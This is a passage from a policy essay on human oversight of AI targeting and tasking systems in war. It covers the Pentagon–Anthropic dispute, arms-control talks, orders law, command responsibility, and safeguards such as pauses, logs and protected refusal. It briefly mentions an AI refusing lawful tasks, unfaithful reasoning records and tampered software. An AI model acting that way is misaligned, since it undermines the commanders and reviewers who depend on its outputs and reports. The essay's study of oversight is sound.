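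The memorandum also bars companies from having the power to disable a military AI system or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help prevent accidents like a faulty update reaching 300 squads in one morning. But the government's approval would not ensure that the battalion commander knew what had changed.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who may set limits on a model's use. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*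 (2026). A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law.

The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed a future in which "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He had a point, because a developer's choices can affect what soldiers do, whether its model frustrates a commander's decision by refusing a lawful task or replaces that decision by assigning tasks itself. But even if the Pentagon removed every restriction that companies impose, its officers might still be unable to check the software's recommendations. Removing those restrictions would also remove one outside check on the military.

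### International talks

The main international talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, also focus on weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not agree to make it legally binding. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), government experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have.

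Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections led to several meetings being cancelled that week. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the talks' outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement is still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

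Even a binding treaty might not cover a minotaur team, because a person in the team pulls the trigger. That would depend on how governments defined selecting a target. If a soldier ordered to follow the AI's directions counts as selecting the target, an armed force could avoid the treaty by keeping a soldier in that role.

In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those uses include decision support. The resolution does not bind states, and collecting their views does not establish agreement on matters such as how much time an officer needs to check a target.

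### Whether a machine's instruction is an order

An AI system cannot be a superior under existing American definitions. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", and Army doctrine defines an order as instructions from superiors to subordinates. Still, a soldier may have a legal duty to do what a screen shows, depending on what a human has ordered.

Suppose a sergeant's display shows the task "hold the mill until 16:40". If the task is only a suggestion from the software, she has no duty to follow it. If a captain read and approved it, it is the captain's order, and the display only transmits it. Under the U.S. *Manual for Courts-Martial*, an order's form and how it is sent do not matter as long as it is understandable.

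The difficult case is the battalion commander's standing instruction to carry out whatever tasks appear. He does not know about the task at the mill, but the sergeant would disobey him if she ignored it. Armies already use automatic signals this way. When a commander orders troops to take cover whenever a siren sounds, those who do so are understood to be obeying the commander.

A siren has one meaning, though, which the commander knew when he gave the order. A planning system can produce thousands of different tasks, including some he would have rejected. If the system assigned the squad to guard a data centre far from the river, the sergeant could argue that the commander never meant his order to cover this. No court seems to have ruled on such a case, so soldiers would have to guess how far the order extends. The battalion could remove much of the doubt by stating which kinds of task the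 software may assign and requiring a human order for the rest.

### The duty to refuse

Soldiers must not obey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot a prisoner. Under the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, someone who commits a war crime on orders can use the order as a defence only if she was legally obliged to obey it, she did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The order also has to come from a government or a superior. A soldier therefore could not defend herself merely by saying that she fired on an instruction from software, and would have to trace that instruction back to a person.

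The farmhouse order was not manifestly unlawful, because the display described an enemy observer and the sergeant believed it. Her better defence would be that she made an honest mistake about the facts. She can avoid punishment because she lacked information, but for the same reason she could not protect the ambulance volunteers.

If she had suspected a mistake and refused, she would have taken a legal risk, because American military law generally allows courts to presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A corporal's memory of some stretchers is a good reason to check a target, but it does not make the order manifestly unlawful.

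The duty depends on soldiers recognising an obvious crime, so it is weaker still when software divides an attack into small tasks. One soldier carries a crate, another watches a window and a third marks a position. Each task is lawful by itself, and none of the soldiers sees that they are preparing an attack on a hospital.

### Command responsibility and the blame of operators

Commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under Additional Protocol I, a superior is not excused if she had information that should have warned her but failed to take feasible measures to prevent or punish the crime.

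The doctrine of command responsibility fits software poorly because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The sergeant is a subordinate, but if she made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the battalion commander to answer for. Investigators would then have to look at his own conduct, including whether he took reasonable precautions before he told squads to comply with the software. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

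A commander's position changes once he receives a warning. If a medic reports on Monday that the software mistakes ambulance radios for enemy radios, the commander leaves his instruction in place, and the squads hit another ambulance station on Tuesday, he can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it. Matthew Miller argues in *Command Responsibility* (2020), a law-journal article, that commanders must understand the purpose, abilities and limits of their weapons, and may need to restrict where and when troops use them. It seems reasonable to ask the same of commanders whose troops use software that chooses targets.

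In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, a chapter on civilian harm by human-AI teams, Devitt explains why the blame may fall on the sergeant instead. Armed forces often attribute unlawful killings to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the institution puts in a situation where they cannot act well. These soldiers may become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame that would otherwise reach designers and senior officers, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

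On Devitt's account, a person deserves blame only if she understood her situation, could intervene and could decide for herself. The sergeant did not know about the radio, had 90 seconds to get an exception from the lieutenant, and was under orders to comply. She fails the first condition and only partly meets the other two. But the log contains her name and the time she pressed "confirm", while the engineer's decision about radios may be hard to find.

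Devitt argues that we should expect this but does not measure how often it happens. Operators can also be excused too easily. If the sergeant had seen the stretchers herself and pressed "confirm" anyway, she would be reckless, because she could foresee the harm and did nothing to prevent it. If she had hidden the warnings on her display to avoid reading them, her ignorance would be her own fault. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if they know what she saw and what she could have done.

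Devitt draws partly on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who thinks armed forces misclassify some civilian deaths as accidents when their own rules and procedures make such deaths likely. Lavender's reported 20-second checks would be an example of such a procedure. Punishing an officer for one bad approval would leave the procedure in place.

### Limits on tempo and enforced pauses

A limit on tempo stops the number of targets from exceeding what the staff can review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting, but they do not propose a minimum time. The formula for review time can be turned round to calculate a limit:

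Maximum items = reviewers × hours ÷ minimum review time

Ten reviewers who work 12 hours each and need at least half an hour per target can handle 240 a day.

How much a daily limit on targets reduces the number of strikes depends on what else limits the attack. Suppose the system proposes 4,000 targets a day, one in ten is wrong, and there are enough aircraft for only 200 strikes. As in the earlier invented example, reviewers have 108 seconds per target and catch a tenth of the mistakes. If the force strikes a random selection of the approved targets, about 18 of the 200 strikes will be wrong. With a limit of 240 targets a day and reviewers who catch 60 percent of the mistakes, the force still carries out 200 strikes, but only about nine are wrong.

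The limit makes the force give up many correct strikes if it has enough aircraft for every target. Suppose the system proposes 400 targets, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers with 18 minutes per target catch half of the wrong ones. They approve 360 correct targets and 20 wrong ones. A limit of 240 targets would prevent about ten wrong strikes, but the force would give up 144 correct ones that day.

No armed force is known to have published a trial of such a limit. The case for it rests on arithmetic and on the accounts from Gaza, in which superiors demanded more targets than officers could check. A limit helps with what Amoroso and colleagues call induced scarcity of time, where the people who created the deadline can relax it, but not when an incoming missile sets the deadline.

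Software can enforce a pause by locking the "confirm" button for a minute, or by issuing no more tasks of a certain kind until somebody has looked at the results. A locked button gives an officer time to consider a strike, but the officer can spend that minute on the next target. Halting the tasks limits how far an error spreads. If a faulty update starts to produce strikes on houses with radios, and the software must stop after five until an officer has examined the sites, the army may hit five houses that day instead of twenty.

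The Cove proposes a milder version. Staff would flag a target if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model had recently changed. A flagged strike could still go ahead, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a later review. An army could also require a pause for flagged targets when the model is new.

Stock exchanges halt trading after sudden price changes. This only partly supports a military pause, because an exchange stops every trader at once, while an enemy will keep moving. A commander therefore needs authority to end the pause early and should have to record the reason.

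### Independent information and protected refusal

An article in The Cove suggests requiring approval from a second authority when a strike might cause serious harm to civilians or when the recommendation comes from a partner. As in the calculation with four levels of command, a second approval adds little if both officers look at the same screen. To address this, the article's proposed script for military lawyers includes a check that the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".

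Gathering independent evidence requires drones, analysts and time, and it is hard when different products draw on the same database. If three maps label a school as a military building because they share a database, they count as one source. At Minab, satellite images and the school's website might have been used to correct the old maps. The experiments on deference offer some support for this safeguard. People were harder to mislead when they had a guide to check the advice against, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

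Protected refusal would let a soldier pause a task she doubts without punishment or a lower score. It should protect her even if she is wrong, as long as she had an honest reason, which the law on unlawful orders does not reliably do. To limit the delay, a refused task could go to a captain instead of being cancelled.

Suppose squads receive 400 tasks a day and eight of them are bad. Sergeants hold half of the bad tasks and also 12 good ones. The captain then has to examine 16 tasks, which takes 80 minutes at five minutes each. The battalion prevents four mistakes and delays 12 good tasks. The delays do little harm if the tasks are strikes on houses, but a five-minute delay could be deadly if another squad is waiting for covering fire. Some soldiers might also use the button to avoid danger. The captain could spot this by reading their reasons, although a false reason is hard to disprove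 during a battle.

There is little evidence on how often soldiers would use a right to refuse. In the obedience experiments, people were free to leave and many continued anyway, so permission alone may not be enough. The Cove ends by reminding Australian officers, "You can say no." That reminder is more useful to a sergeant who has practised refusing and has seen her superiors accept a refusal.

### Logs, override drills and named issuers

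A log should preserve what the system recommended, what data and model it used, which options it dropped, what the reviewer opened and how long the review took. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want a readable record of the system's reasoning. They recognise that this record may not reflect how the system reached its answer, and propose that the Pentagon require suppliers to provide faithful records and declare any limits.

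Logging barely delays an attack. Its main burdens are storage, secrecy and the staff needed to read the logs. The Cove proposes that units write a review after strikes that used AI, naming the model and the evidence, and that higher formations combine these reviews. Those formations might then notice patterns across strikes, such as that twenty destroyed houses all had radios. A log that records only the sergeant's click would make her even easier to blame, so it also has to show the decisions of engineers and commanders. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to use technology that relevant personnel can audit, which suggests that requiring the same of advice software is practical.

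In an override drill, trainers insert wrong recommendations and record who catches them. They need to test each officer on more than a few errors, because an officer who normally misses half of them has a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The errors must also resemble real ones, or staff will learn to recognise the planted ones. Units would separately have to practise working without the software, so that they can switch it off.

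Drills take time from other training, and the evidence that they work is incomplete. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend training operators, commanders and technicians in how these systems fail, and the White House memorandum orders a new AI curriculum for the national security workforce. Devitt suggests interviewing people about how responsible they feel for particular decisions. After a drill, trainers could ask the sergeant whether she thought she was allowed to stop a task, because better information on her display will not be enough if she thought she wasn't.

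Finally, each order could carry the name of the human who issued it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one person to be accountable for each engagement that relies on AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. If the sergeant's display named the captain who ordered her to hold the mill, she would know whom to call and whose order she was legally following.

Putting an officer's name on each task is easy, but if one captain issues 4,000 tasks a day, his name does not show that he considered each one. The Cove's procedure for strikes requires more of the commander. An operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander repeats each item before authorising the strike. This shows that the commander heard the information, but not that he could judge it. No published test has measured whether naming an issuer improves decisions.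 Under Devitt's conditions, it would be unfair to hold someone accountable without giving them the information and power to refuse.

### The argument that slower forces lose

The strongest military objection to these safeguards is that they could lead to defeat in battle and the deaths of the people they are meant to protect. The new American targeting doctrine, according to NDTV, warns that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If an enemy can find and hit a gun crew in two minutes, a crew that waits five minutes for permission to fire will probably die before it gets an answer, so one side cannot solve the problem by slowing down alone.

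The objection applies only to safeguards that delay an action, and only when the delay matters. The table compares two cases, a ship that has seconds to shoot down a missile and a campaign of air strikes on buildings.

| Safeguard | Against a missile seconds away | In a fast campaign against buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on tempo | Fails | Survives, and costs least where aircraft or munitions already limit the number of strikes |
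| Enforced pause | Fails | Survives, especially for new models and rules |
| Independent information | Survives only if a second sensor is already connected | Survives |
| Protected refusal | Mostly fails, because there is no time to use it | Survives |
| Logs | Survive | Survive |
| Override drills | Survive, because they happen beforehand | Survive |
| Named issuer | Survives as the name of whoever switched the defence on | Survives if each issuer has few enough orders to examine |

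In missile defence, the remaining safeguards work mostly before or after the shot, so people have little chance to stop a particular mistake. A commander can compensate by allowing automatic fire only in a small area, for a short time and against objects that move like missiles. It would be reckless to give software the same permission to send squads into a town.

Most wars involve both kinds of situation, and a building can become an urgent target when a commander believes a missile launcher is about to leave it. If officers may declare any target urgent, they will be tempted to do so whenever the queue is long. The armed force would have to record each exception and check later whether the deadline was real.

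Speed can also have less value than it seems. A fast force that hits 100 targets a day, 60 of them correct, does less damage to the enemy than a slower force that hits 80, 72 of them correct. A faster system may be just as accurate, so this example does not show that careful forces usually win. But a commander needs to know both how many targets are hit and how many are correct before she drops a review to save time.

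Some safeguards protect the army's own soldiers. If an enemy has tampered with the software and it sends a squad to a mined ford, a sergeant who can pause the task and send a scout may save the squad. Scouting would take several minutes, but without the right to pause, she would lead her soldiers into the minefield.
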